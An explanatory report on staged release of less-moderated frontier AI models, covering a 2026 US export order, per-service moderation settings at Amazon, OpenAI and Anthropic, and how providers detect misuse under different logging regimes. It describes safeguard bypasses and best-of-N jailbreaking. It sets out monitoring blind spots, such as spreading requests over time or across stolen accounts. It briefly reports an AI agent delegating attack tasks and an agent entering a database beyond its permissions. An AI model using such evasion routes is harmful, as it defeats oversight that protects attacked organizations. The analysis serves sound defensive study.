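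Three days after that launch, the US government imposed a limit based on nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

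The government had required Anthropic to get a license before any "export" of the models. US export rules count the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order applied even inside Anthropic's own offices. Treating use of a model over the internet as an export was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that supported the opposite view, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority.

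Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, describes his letter. The Amazon researchers' bypass, the order's immediate trigger, explains the action against Fable 5 better than the action against Mythos 5, whose users did not need a bypass.

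A second concern, a customer's foreign ties, fits Mythos better. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. If so, it was not enough for officials that a customer was based in an allied country.

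Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the bypass. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if Anthropic is right, blocking foreigners from Fable 5 denied them very little that they could not get elsewhere.

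The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview, so some defenders kept a powerful model throughout. According to heise online, several companies told Bloomberg that they still had Mythos Preview, and two of them, the network company Cisco and the security consultancy Dragos, confirmed this officially.

The order, however, left ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, without access. On June 1, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The offer followed months of negotiation, including a trip by European Commission officials to San Francisco in late May, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. Heise online reports that ENISA "lost access" after the order, but The Next Web describes an offer that the order interrupted, so the agency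 may have lost a promised place before it could use the model. By late June the Commission was discussing access with the White House as well as Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that his letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, so for a few days some customers could legally use the less-moderated version while nobody could use the version with more safeguards. This made some sense if the government trusted the listed institutions more than it trusted Fable 5's classifiers.

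The letter also exempted foreign employees of the listed institutions and of Anthropic, so access now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality. A French engineer at a listed American company could now use Mythos 5, but one at ENISA could not. The change made the limit much easier to enforce, because Anthropic could check an account against a list of organizations without knowing anyone's citizenship. Lutnick kept the right to change the scope of the license requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

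Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted its controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 did not return to everyone who had been using it. Anthropic had restored it for a set of US organizations and was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. ENISA's access became public only on September 10, almost three months after the original order, when a Commission spokesperson confirmed it to Newman (2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

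### What a regional group can reveal about other places

A provider that starts with customers in one country will learn mostly about that country. Language is one reason. A classifier trained mostly on English examples may miss a threat written in Tagalog slang or block a harmless Tagalog idiom. If 98% of the 100,000 requests in an American trial are in English, only 2,000 are in other languages, and perhaps a few dozen of those are in Tagalog. Finding no problems in those few dozen would be very weak evidence that a release in the Philippines would go well.

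Law also affects what counts as misuse. A media company testing looser filters in the United States might generate satire about a king without anyone objecting, but insulting the monarch in Thailand can lead to years in prison. The American trial would count the satire as approved work and would not show how often Thai customers would ask for such material, or whether the provider would have to give their prompts to the police.

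Threats also differ by region. Attackers in South Korea have often hidden malicious code in documents for Hangul, a word processor that few people use elsewhere. A group of American users would make few requests about Hangul, so the provider would learn little about how well the model can attack it or how well its classifiers recognize such attempts. Fraud similarly depends on local banks and payment systems.

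Some evidence from a trial in one region applies to others. A memory flaw in a widely used web browser works the same way in the US and Taiwan, and the code that exploits it looks much the same whatever language the programmer speaks. A US trial of a cyber configuration can therefore provide useful information for other regions about the model's abilities and its false positives on common kinds of code. A US trial of a configuration for violent or sexual content is probably less informative for other regions, because judgments about that content depend more on language and custom.

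A trial that limits only the cloud region might still include customers from many countries, so the provider could learn about use outside that region. It would need to record each customer's country and the language of requests, or it could mistake a nearly all-American sample for an international one. A provider with 200 places to fill could also deliberately choose some customers abroad. This would give less evidence about any one country but a better chance of finding a problem that American customers would never encounter.

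A regional limit also gives little protection to people outside the region. If a city tests a new bus route in one district, a failure mostly affects that district, but an approved user of a model in Ohio can attack a server in Peru. The limit does reduce the number of possible attackers, which may be reason enough to use it.

### Defenders outside the region

The main objection to a geographic limit is that it leaves defenders abroad exposed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out in a commentary that the June order sorted people by nationality instead of by the threat they posed. The order denied the models to a French or British expert protecting critical infrastructure, but did not restrict an American cybercriminal. Anthropic's decision to shut off access for everyone also stopped the criminal, but the order did not require that. The European Commission also objected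 that security measures should not discriminate against partners.

Shutting out allied defenders can also hurt the country that does it. American and European companies run much of the same software, so when a German researcher finds a flaw and the vendor fixes it, American users get the patch too. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that access to such models can help cyber defenders worldwide. Many American security professionals also opposed the order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026), more than 100 experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it could help US adversaries more than it hurt them.

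The security argument for regional limits is that access abroad is harder to supervise. An American court can order an American company to hand over its records, and the police can arrest an employee who misuses the model. With a foreign customer, the US government may have to ask another government for help, and a hostile one will refuse. An honest foreign company can also have owners, suppliers or staff under pressure from an intelligence service. Given Mythos 5's hacking abilities, one such customer could do a lot of harm. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities provide a factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence, but notes that nobody had previously used those grounds to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

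This reply justifies checking foreign customers more carefully, and perhaps refusing some countries altogether, but not treating ENISA like a Russian intelligence unit. A license requirement could have let allied defenders through one at a time, but the first exemptions, two weeks later, went to US institutions and their staff. Officials might answer that they had to act within days and that a ban on all foreigners was the quickest rule to write. That is a fair defense of what they did on the first evening, but it became weaker with each week that a known, vetted agency in an allied country stayed off the list, because the June 26 letter had shown that the government could approve organizations by name.

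## Limiting the inference product

A less-moderated configuration may work in one of a provider's services but not in another, even for an approved customer using the right cloud region. The model's weights only generate text, and the service built around them determines which requests reach the model, which filters check the answers, what the provider records, who may connect and how someone can turn the model off. These controls may differ when a provider sells the same model through an app, an API and a partner's cloud.

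OpenAI, for example, uses different cybersecurity safeguards in its API and in Codex, its coding agent, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. Safeguards can also differ between endpoints of the same API. Approved customers can use GPT-6.1 Terra with fewer refusals through the Responses endpoint, but OpenAI keeps the model's standard safeguards on the Chat Completions endpoint.

Amazon's Nova models also vary by service. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, a document from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes the model's filters and safety tests on Amazon Bedrock, which runs models from several companies. AWS warns that some of the description does not apply to customized versions on SageMaker, a separate Amazon service, or to the public website where people can try Nova.

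A provider that offers a less-moderated configuration in only one service has one set of filters to adjust and test. It can also pick the service that keeps the best records and has the most reliable off switch. But customers who built their software around another service have to rewrite it or go without the configuration.

### Amazon Nova's moderation settings

Amazon launched Customizable Content Moderation Settings on October 21, 2025. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced them for two models, Nova Lite and Nova Pro, in one cloud region, US East (N. Virginia).

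AWS's *Responsible use* lists material that Nova moderates by default, including content that promotes or facilitates violence, profanity, malware or the use of alcohol and tobacco.

A customer who needs looser settings asks its AWS account manager, and Amazon decides whether to approve the business use. They also discuss which of four policy areas to loosen:

- Safety, which covers dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances
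- Sensitive content, which includes profanity, nudity and bullying
- Fairness, which concerns bias and culture
- Security, which covers malware and other malicious content

At an Amazon conference in December 2025, product manager Dan Sinnreich said that customers in cybersecurity tend to need only the security area, while film and television work often involves the other three together. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of the talk, also records a demonstration in which Sinnreich gave Nova a log from a compromised computer and asked why the commands were malicious. The standard model refused, and the customized one explained the attack.

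*Teaching models to forget*, a later AWS post by Qian Hu and colleagues, describes how an approved customer sets up the looser version. Amazon shares an adapter, a small add-on to the model, with the customer's AWS account. The customer accepts the adapter and copies it into the account, where it appears in Bedrock as a custom model with its own identifier. The customer then creates an on-demand deployment of the custom model, paying by use instead of renting dedicated capacity. The customer's software sends requests to the deployment's identifier instead of the standard model's. Amazon's sample request goes to Northern Virginia.

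The adapter affects only one of Nova's layers of moderation. An input filter checks each request before the model sees it, and an output filter checks the answer afterward. Amazon loosens the output filter to match the approved areas, because it could otherwise block answers that the adapter allows. According to the transcript, Amazon customizes the input filter much less, so it may still block a request before the adapted model sees it. The looser output filter applies only to requests that use the custom model, so two applications at the same company can be moderated differently even though they share the same underlying weights.

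AWS does not let any customer loosen the controls that prevent harm to children and preserve privacy, even if it has approved changes in other areas. Bedrock also checks uploaded images for apparent child sexual abuse material, blocks any such images and may report them to the authorities. This check runs outside the model, so an adapter cannot change it.

Customers can also add their own filters through a product called Bedrock Guardrails. A broadcaster with the safety area loosened could let its writers describe a shooting but block requests for instructions on building the gun. Each of the four areas is broad, so a customer who needs one topic gets several others with it. The filters make up for this only if the customer sets them up.

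### Refusals before and after

The published test results concern Nova 2 Lite, a newer model than the two in the October 2025 launch. It is also one of the few Nova models with a clear future, since Amazon is keeping it while it retires most of the others, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*. AWS compared the share of test prompts that the standard and customized versions refused:

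| Test prompts | Standard version | Customized version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 86.51% | 32.77% |
| Security | 91.61% | 45.73% |
| Sensitive content | 79.02% | 33.58% |
| Fairness | 51.84% | 23.83% |
| Red-team prompts | 98.10% | 47% |

The customized version lost little general ability. Its scores fell from 94.12% to 92.57% on following instructions, from 86.40% to 85.20% on math, and from 74.80% to 73% on writing code.

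The settings clearly reduce refusals, but a security team whose requests resembled the test prompts would still get a refusal almost half the time, which is a high rate for a product the team had to apply for.

The red-team result is the hardest to interpret because AWS does not describe the prompts, which red-teamers write to provoke harmful responses. The share that Nova did not refuse rose from about 2% to 53%. This increase was intended if all the prompts fell within the areas that the adapter was meant to loosen. If some asked for other kinds of harmful help, the adapter weakened safeguards that should have stayed in place.

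AWS states that the customized model behaves identically to the standard one in areas the customer has not selected. The published figures can't confirm this, because refusals fell in all four areas and AWS gives no results for a version with only one area loosened. A customer approved only for security can't tell from these figures whether the model also became freer with advice about weapons. AWS also reports no before-and-after results for the fixed protections.

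A lower refusal rate does not mean every additional answer is harmful. In a separate test, AWS found that the standard Nova 2 Lite responded safely to 95.8% of 1,400 prompts meant to draw out bias, yet it refused only 51.84% of the fairness prompts in the table. The prompts may have differed, but a model can also respond safely without refusing, for instance by correcting the stereotype in a question. Many of the responses to the 53% of red-team prompts may therefore be harmless. A model can also respond without being useful, for instance by summarizing threatening messages but leaving out the threats.

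AWS also doesn't report the number of prompts or whether the output filter was on during the test. The most useful addition would be separate refusal rates for prompts that approved customers need answered and prompts that no customer should get answered. Fewer refusals would be beneficial for the first group but harmful for the second, and the current figures combine them.

### Daybreak's request switch

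OpenAI's Daybreak program leaves the choice of safeguards open until the customer sends a request. In Codex, the user's Daybreak switch is off by default, even after an administrator has turned Daybreak on. On the Responses endpoint, the customer's software sets a field to select standard safeguards, Daybreak Blue, or Daybreak Red.

The field is separate from the choice of model. OpenAI notes that selecting Red does not switch a request to a cyber-specific model, and that naming such a model does not grant access to it. To use GPT-5.6 Cyber through OpenAI's API, a customer needs a project with Red turned on, a key from that project, the model's exact name and the Red setting. With Blue selected, GPT-6 Sol refuses less, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards and needs Red to relax them.

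When GPT-5.5 was the main model, OpenAI separated this traffic more crudely, by telling customers to reserve an entire organization or workspace for internal security work. Later it offered Blue and Red under their own model names. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue*, Blue works on the Responses endpoint but not for batch processing or fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). Excluding fine-tuning has a safety benefit, since further training could weaken the refusals that Blue leaves in place, although OpenAI does not give this as its reason.

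With the current design, a company can keep a Daybreak project next to its ordinary ones, and a security team can use standard safeguards for most of the day and loosen them for an hour of exploit testing. This reduces the traffic that runs with looser safeguards. It also makes mistakes easier, because a wrong key and a wrong setting are now enough to send traffic to Daybreak by accident. Previously, someone had to connect an application to a different organization to make that mistake.

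The default is clearer for some models than for others. If a request to GPT-6.1 Terra omits the Daybreak field, it gets standard safeguards. For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI tells customers to select the standard setting when they want standard safeguards. Some earlier models keep their existing behavior in products that have no switch. A careful customer would therefore specify the setting in every request.

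### Mythos 5 on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon also sells access to other companies' less-moderated configurations through Bedrock. Mythos 5 has its own model name there, according to AWS's *Claude Mythos 5*, the model's reference page. GPT-5.6 Cyber came to Bedrock two months later, and AWS's *Daybreak Red* lists limits much like those on Mythos:

| | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on Bedrock | June 9, 2026 | August 12, 2026 |
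| Cloud region | Northern Virginia | Ohio |
| Routing to other regions | None | None |
| Bedrock endpoints | One of two | One of two |
| Service tier | Standard only | Standard only |

The regional table for Mythos 5 lists only Northern Virginia and rules out cross-region routing, so a request cannot be routed to a region where nobody has set up the restricted model. An earlier version of the AWS page lists the same region and tier, so neither limit had loosened by the time of the update.

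The four service tiers are different ways to buy the same model. Standard charges by use, with no commitment. Priority costs more and responds faster, Flex costs less for work that can wait, and Reserved gives a customer dedicated capacity for a fixed term. Mythos 5 is available only on Standard, and AWS does not explain why. The restriction limits how much a customer can run at once, and it might make access easier to withdraw, because Amazon has not promised anyone capacity for a year. Those effects may be the reason for it, but a shortage of computing capacity or the model's preview status could explain it just as well. The tier does not change what the model refuses, so offering Mythos 5 on the other three would be weak evidence that Amazon or Anthropic had come to trust customers more.

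Customers must also agree to share data with Anthropic before they can use Mythos 5, which is unusual for Bedrock and matters for monitoring.

### Counting, comparing and cutting off traffic

A separate identifier or switch lets a provider label every request that uses looser safeguards. Suppose approved customers send a provider 200,000 requests a day, and 6,000 of them go to a less-moderated configuration. If one customer's daily requests to that configuration jump from 100 to 3,000 overnight, the provider can notice before anyone reads a prompt. The same jump would look like ordinary variation in the total of 200,000.

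How easily the provider can count traffic depends on the design. A Nova customer's custom model has an identifier in that customer's account, which is enough to separate its traffic from everyone else's. All Mythos 5 customers on Bedrock use the same model name, so Amazon also needs the account to separate their traffic. With Daybreak, requests with standard and reduced safeguards both use the name GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI also needs to record the safeguard setting to tell them apart later.

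The label also lets a provider compare the two versions, but simple comparisons can mislead because customers send their most sensitive work to the looser one. If an abuse detector flags 4% of requests to the looser version and 0.5% of requests to the standard one, the difference may come entirely from the requests. Amazon avoided this problem in its refusal test by giving both versions the same prompts. A provider could do the same with a sample of real requests, if its agreements with customers allow it to keep and reuse them.

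Finally, the provider can cut off a customer's access to the looser version and leave the standard one running. Suspending the customer's whole account could also shut down its customer service chatbot. A provider that can withdraw only the looser version has less reason to hesitate when it suspects misuse.

OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to its cyber models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If customers attach a code to each request that identifies the person using the software, OpenAI can suspend only that person, after human review and warnings. Without these codes, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization, so one analyst's requests could cut off all 300 analysts at a security firm.

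It is less clear how Amazon would withdraw a Nova adapter, because the customer has copied it into their own account and AWS does not explain what happens to the copy if approval ends. Amazon still runs the service in which the adapter works, so it could presumably disable the deployment. It could also restore the standard output filter for that custom model. The model would still generate the restricted material, but the filter might stop it before it reached the customer.

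Hosting a restricted model with a partner adds a check on new customers but may delay the removal of existing ones. To use GPT-5.6 Cyber on Bedrock, a customer first needs OpenAI's approval and then has to request access through its AWS account team. If OpenAI withdraws its approval, how soon the customer loses access on Bedrock depends on how quickly the two companies pass that decision along.

### Traffic sent to the wrong version

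To move an application to a customized Nova model, a developer only has to replace the model identifier. The price and the rest of the code stay the same. This is convenient for approved work, but it also makes it easy to loosen the safeguards on other work by accident.

A television studio might have approval to use customized Nova for drafting violent scripts and also run a public chatbot for fans of its shows. If the script tool and the chatbot read the model's identifier from one shared settings file, a developer who changes it for the script tool could unknowingly change it for the chatbot too. Bedrock would accept the chatbot's requests because they come from an approved account. Most fans would ask about plots and actors and get the same answers as before, so nobody at the studio would notice until a teenager asked the chatbot how a character made his weapon.

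The separate identifier could expose this mistake, since the script tool's traffic would suddenly include thousands of short questions from fans. The studio could also prevent it. AWS lets customers control who can use their customized Nova models, so an administrator could allow only the script tool. The chatbot would then return an error, which is embarrassing but much safer. The studio has to set up this protection itself, because Amazon's approval covers the whole account, including any programs that talk to the public.

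OpenAI has built some of the separation into Daybreak. It does not allow Daybreak in an organization's default project, where a developer who never chose a project might be working. In other projects, only an organization owner can turn it on, not a project owner. These rules reduce accidents but cannot stop someone from pasting a key from the Daybreak project into a public application whose requests already select Blue or Red.

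If a setup points to the wrong place, OpenAI tells customers to pause testing, identify the intended internal project, replace any wrong key and confirm whether to remove or roll back the old setup. Changes to API projects can take about 15 minutes to apply, and a public application that has reached Daybreak may stay exposed during that time, so the customer should stop the application before changing the project's settings.

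Mistakes in the other direction are safer but can distort the evidence from a trial. An approved analyst may still get standard safeguards by using the wrong endpoint, model or project, or by forgetting the switch. OpenAI warns that an ordinary response does not confirm that Daybreak is on, and that refusals can occur even when it is, because some safeguards remain even with Red. If the analyst complains about refusals and nobody checks the settings, OpenAI could conclude that Daybreak blocks too much legitimate work when the requests never used it.

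## What providers can monitor

Once a provider can tell which requests use a less-moderated configuration, it can look for misuse among them. What it can find depends on which records it keeps, how long it keeps them and who may read them. Customers who want fewer safeguards often want the provider to keep as little data as possible.

### From a request to a suspension

Suppose a provider has approved a security company, which wrote on its application that it tests online shops. Someone using the company's API key then asks for code to exploit a flaw in a water pump controller. The request comes with the company's account, project and looser moderation setting attached, so the provider can immediately tell which customer's approval it relies on.

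Software then classifies the request and the model's answer. Microsoft's classifiers on Azure, for example, check for several categories of harmful content and assign a severity level. Providers may keep these results even when they discard the text. Some Anthropic customers have zero data retention, which means Anthropic does not keep their prompts and responses after processing them, but it still keeps the classifier results to enforce its usage policy.

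Other software searches for patterns across requests. Microsoft's system scores how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behavior looks intentional, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. A single question about a water pump might get a low score, but thirty such questions in a week, mixed with questions about silencing the pump's alarms, would probably score much higher.

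A high score can be wrong, so Microsoft may have an AI model check a sample of the flagged exchanges. If the model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable, authorized employees may read the exchanges, but they need a team manager's approval and use specially secured computers. For Azure resources in the European Economic Area, these employees are also located in that area.

Once Microsoft has confirmed that the behavior passes its threshold for abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. The company in the example might reply that it has just signed a water utility as a client, and send the contract. Or it might discover that none of its employees made the request, which would suggest a stolen key. The provider could not have learned either fact from the request. Customers who do not fix the problem can lose access, and Microsoft may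 not give them a chance to explain if the abuse is severe or recurs.

### What a small, known group makes easier

The water pump request looks odd only because the provider can compare it with the customer's application for access. From an anonymous account, it would not stand out among millions of technical questions. OpenAI tells Daybreak customers to use the organization, workspace and API project named in their approval, which lets OpenAI compare each project's traffic with a stated purpose.

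Comparing a customer's requests with its stated purpose is less useful when the statement is vague. "Penetration testing for clients," for example, covers nearly any target. A provider could ask customers to register each job, with the systems they will test and the dates, and use software to check the targets in their requests against that list. This would catch more misuse than relying on a general statement, but customers would have to do more paperwork and tell the provider which companies are having their defenses tested.

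Human reviewers can also read a larger share of flagged requests when the group of users is small. Suppose approved customers send 6,000 requests a day to a less-moderated configuration and classifiers flag 4% of them. Reading those 240 requests at five minutes each would take 20 hours, which three reviewers could finish in a working day. If a general release brought 100 million requests a day and classifiers flagged only 0.5%, the provider would need more than 5,000 reviewers to give each flag the same attention, so it would have to leave most of that work to software.

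A small group also makes it easier to find who is responsible for misuse. If a distinctive exploit turns up in an attack, the provider can search the records of 200 organizations and contact the one that requested it. Every organization in the group has signed a contract and has a reputation to lose. OpenAI can narrow the search to one person if the customer has added OpenAI's codes for individual users to its requests.

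The customer responsible for an account may not be the one misusing it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved credentials stolen or misappropriated from business customers. An allowlist makes such credentials more valuable to a thief because they give access that a new account would not. The approved customer can help the provider work out when the theft happened and which requests the customer made.

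### Fewer safeguards and fewer records

A law firm that wants unfiltered summaries of abuse testimony usually owes its client confidentiality. A bank's security team that wants working exploits has to describe unpatched vulnerabilities in the bank's systems. The standard safeguards get in the way of both customers' work because the material is sensitive, and for the same reason both are reluctant to let a provider store it.

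When a provider stops blocking a type of request, it depends more on noticing misuse afterward. If it also stops keeping records, it relies mostly on having approved the right people.

Providers differ on whether customers can have both weaker filters and less monitoring. Azure customers can apply for weaker filters and for modified abuse monitoring. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak does not include zero data retention, which customers must arrange separately. Without it, OpenAI by default keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. OpenAI makes customers who opt for less logging responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

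To compare what providers can detect under each arrangement, suppose a criminal has taken over an approved account and plans to break into a hospital's computer systems. He splits the job into 40 requests over six weeks. Each request looks like routine security testing, and it is clear that he is working on one target without permission only when the requests are read together.

### Monitoring without human readers

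Azure's modified abuse monitoring removes human review. Software still looks for abuse, and Microsoft still contacts customers about what it finds, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate. For example, a criminal's 40 requests might each get a mild score but add up to a suspicious total. If the automated review of those requests is inconclusive, no Microsoft employee can read them to determine what they mean.

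The lack of human review also makes false positives harder to correct. A crime writer's scene and a real threat can get the same severity level, but a human reviewer could often tell them apart quickly. Under modified monitoring, Microsoft depends more on the customer's explanation, so it tells these customers to be ready to answer its notices to avoid a service interruption.

Amazon keeps even less, as AWS states that Bedrock, the service that runs customized Nova, does not store or review prompts or responses. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* gives more detail about abuse detection on another service, SageMaker Inference. AWS may run classifiers on the inputs and outputs of Nova Forge models, which customers build from Nova. The classifiers assign a type of harm and a level of confidence, and AWS uses these results to look for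 recurring behavior without storing the text or letting anyone read it. If AWS finds a possible violation, it may ask the customer about it, and it can suspend a customer who does not respond or will not comply.

Records like these would be hard to interpret for a less-moderated configuration. A security team with approval to analyze malware will routinely set off a malware classifier. If the team produces 900 flags from legitimate work in six weeks and the criminal adds 40, AWS would see only a slight increase. Without the text of the requests, AWS could not check afterward whether 40 of them concerned the same hospital.

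Bedrock customers can choose to store their own prompts and responses. If an approved customer hasn't turned this on, neither Amazon nor the customer has the text, and past use may be impossible to investigate. Amazon could require customers to keep these logs as a condition of approval for customized moderation, without reading the logs itself.

### Thirty days of text

Anthropic has a stricter rule for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts to Mythos-class models, and the models' outputs, to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The rule applies to both Fable and Mythos, so it also covers customers with the standard safeguards.

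Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent involved in an operation against roughly 50 organizations delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Software that examined each request separately could easily miss how those tasks were connected.

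With access to the text, Anthropic's software could connect the requests about the hospital by target as well as by type of harm. If he spaced the 40 requests evenly over the six weeks, the 30-day log would contain about 29 of them at the end. If he spread them over 300 days, it would contain only about four at a time. Anthropic can keep flagged content for longer, but that helps only if something about the early requests looks suspicious.

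Anthropic's employees cannot read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Reviewers can therefore examine a single bad request in context and recognize a false positive without relying on the customer's account.

In June, Anthropic gave reducing false positives as one reason for its data retention policy. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that new cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. This is weak evidence that retaining data helped, because part of the improvement came from letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards had restricted. The announcement gives no separate figure for improvements based on the stored data.

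When customers use Anthropic's models through Bedrock, the retained data stays in AWS. When they use Google's agent platform, it stays in Google's cloud. An investigation in either case may need the cloud company's help.

### Records in the customer's own cloud

Two newer systems look for patterns across requests without giving the provider's staff access to the text. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards two weeks later. In both, the customer can store its prompts and responses in cloud storage it controls, and the monitoring software analyzes the stored text.

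The systems differ in what the provider learns when the software finds something. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it in its own records, and can choose to share some of the content with OpenAI, for instance to appeal a decision.

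Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff do any human review by default. These alerts, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec, so the customer's investigators have to look those up in their own storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

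A good security team may review alerts better than Anthropic could, because it knows which tests its company has authorized. The arrangement works much less well if the customer is dishonest, because a fraudulent consultancy would receive the warning about its own attack. A dishonest employee on the team that handles alerts might also receive the warning about their own. OpenAI's signal gives OpenAI some protection against a dishonest customer, but the category and severity level may be the same for a criminal's exploit and one that an approved tester needs.

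Here is what each arrangement could tell the provider:

| Arrangement | One bad request | A pattern spread over weeks | A false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's modified abuse monitoring | Type and severity of the content | Repeated flags and signs of intent, with possible loss of accuracy | Mainly the customer's explanation |
| Amazon's automated detection | Type of harm and the classifier's confidence | Repeated flags, with no stored text to compare | Mainly the customer's explanation |
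| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Full text, if a reviewer has grounds to open it | Links between requests and accounts within 30 days | Full text, which reviewers can use to correct the classifier |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Category and severity | Category and severity of a pattern that software found in the text | Whatever the customer chooses to share |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Probably the classifier's result | Little directly, because the alert goes to the customer | Whatever the customer chooses to share |

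The last column matters for a staged rollout because a provider needs to know how often its remaining safeguards interfere with approved work. With the newer systems, the provider gets text only from customers who volunteer it. Customers have much more reason to share a false alarm that cut off their access than a real case of misuse by an employee. The examples that reach the provider could therefore make its monitoring look less accurate than it is.

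Neither company says in its announcement whether the software can connect activity from different customers. If it can't, a thief with keys stolen from five customers could run about an eighth of the job through each customer's account and do the rest himself, and no customer's records would contain the whole pattern.

OpenAI can also keep more data about particular customers. After notifying a customer in writing, it can withdraw zero data retention for certain models and keep the content in encrypted logs on its own servers. Software can check these logs, but people cannot read them unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. The advance notice gives honest customers time to object or move sensitive work elsewhere, but it also alerts dishonest customers, who may then stop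 their misuse or move it to another account.

### Which systems are in use

Microsoft and Amazon describe their arrangements as current features of their services. Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched and is still the default for Mythos 5.2.

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on November 24 that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had entered public beta. It works on Anthropic's own platform, including the version on AWS, and on Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all data stays within its environment. Anthropic's *API and data retention* now lists the new system alongside the older form of zero data retention, which Anthropic calls "legacy."

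Private Safety Processing also appears to be running. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described a test with early customers, and OpenAI planned to start a wider rollout in September. OpenAI's documentation now offers it as a form of zero data retention for customers who set up their own storage. If a request fails in a project that uses zero data retention, OpenAI tells approved GPT-6 Cyber customers to check that they have set up Private Safety Processing. This suggests at least some users of OpenAI's most restricted cyber model already depend on it.

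In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until its own system was ready. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it extended the exception to eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero data retention. The exception is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasons for the 30-day rule, because it let some customers use a less-moderated model without the monitoring across requests that Anthropic considered necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.

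Anthropic had vetted these customers, which makes the exception easier to defend because a known bank is unlikely to plan a cyberattack. But vetting does not prevent someone from stealing a bank's credentials, one of the risks Anthropic had used to justify keeping the data.

### What happens outside the service

All these arrangements cover only what passes through the provider's service. Once a tester has copied an exploit onto a laptop, the provider cannot see whether the tester runs it against a client's test server or an unrelated hospital's systems, and the request and answer are the same in either case.

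A provider can see more when the model runs the test itself as an agent. The results of its commands usually return to the model as text, so a complete record may show which computer it entered and what it found there. The record can also show when an agent goes beyond what its user wanted, for instance by exploiting a flaw to enter a database it has no permission to use. An attacker who expects monitoring can avoid most of it by asking the model only for the tool and running it elsewhere.

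Monitoring can also miss misuse in less technical work. A studio using customized Nova might ask for a cruel, threatening message from one character to another. If an employee then sends that message to a former partner, the studio's records will contain what looks like a line of dialogue.

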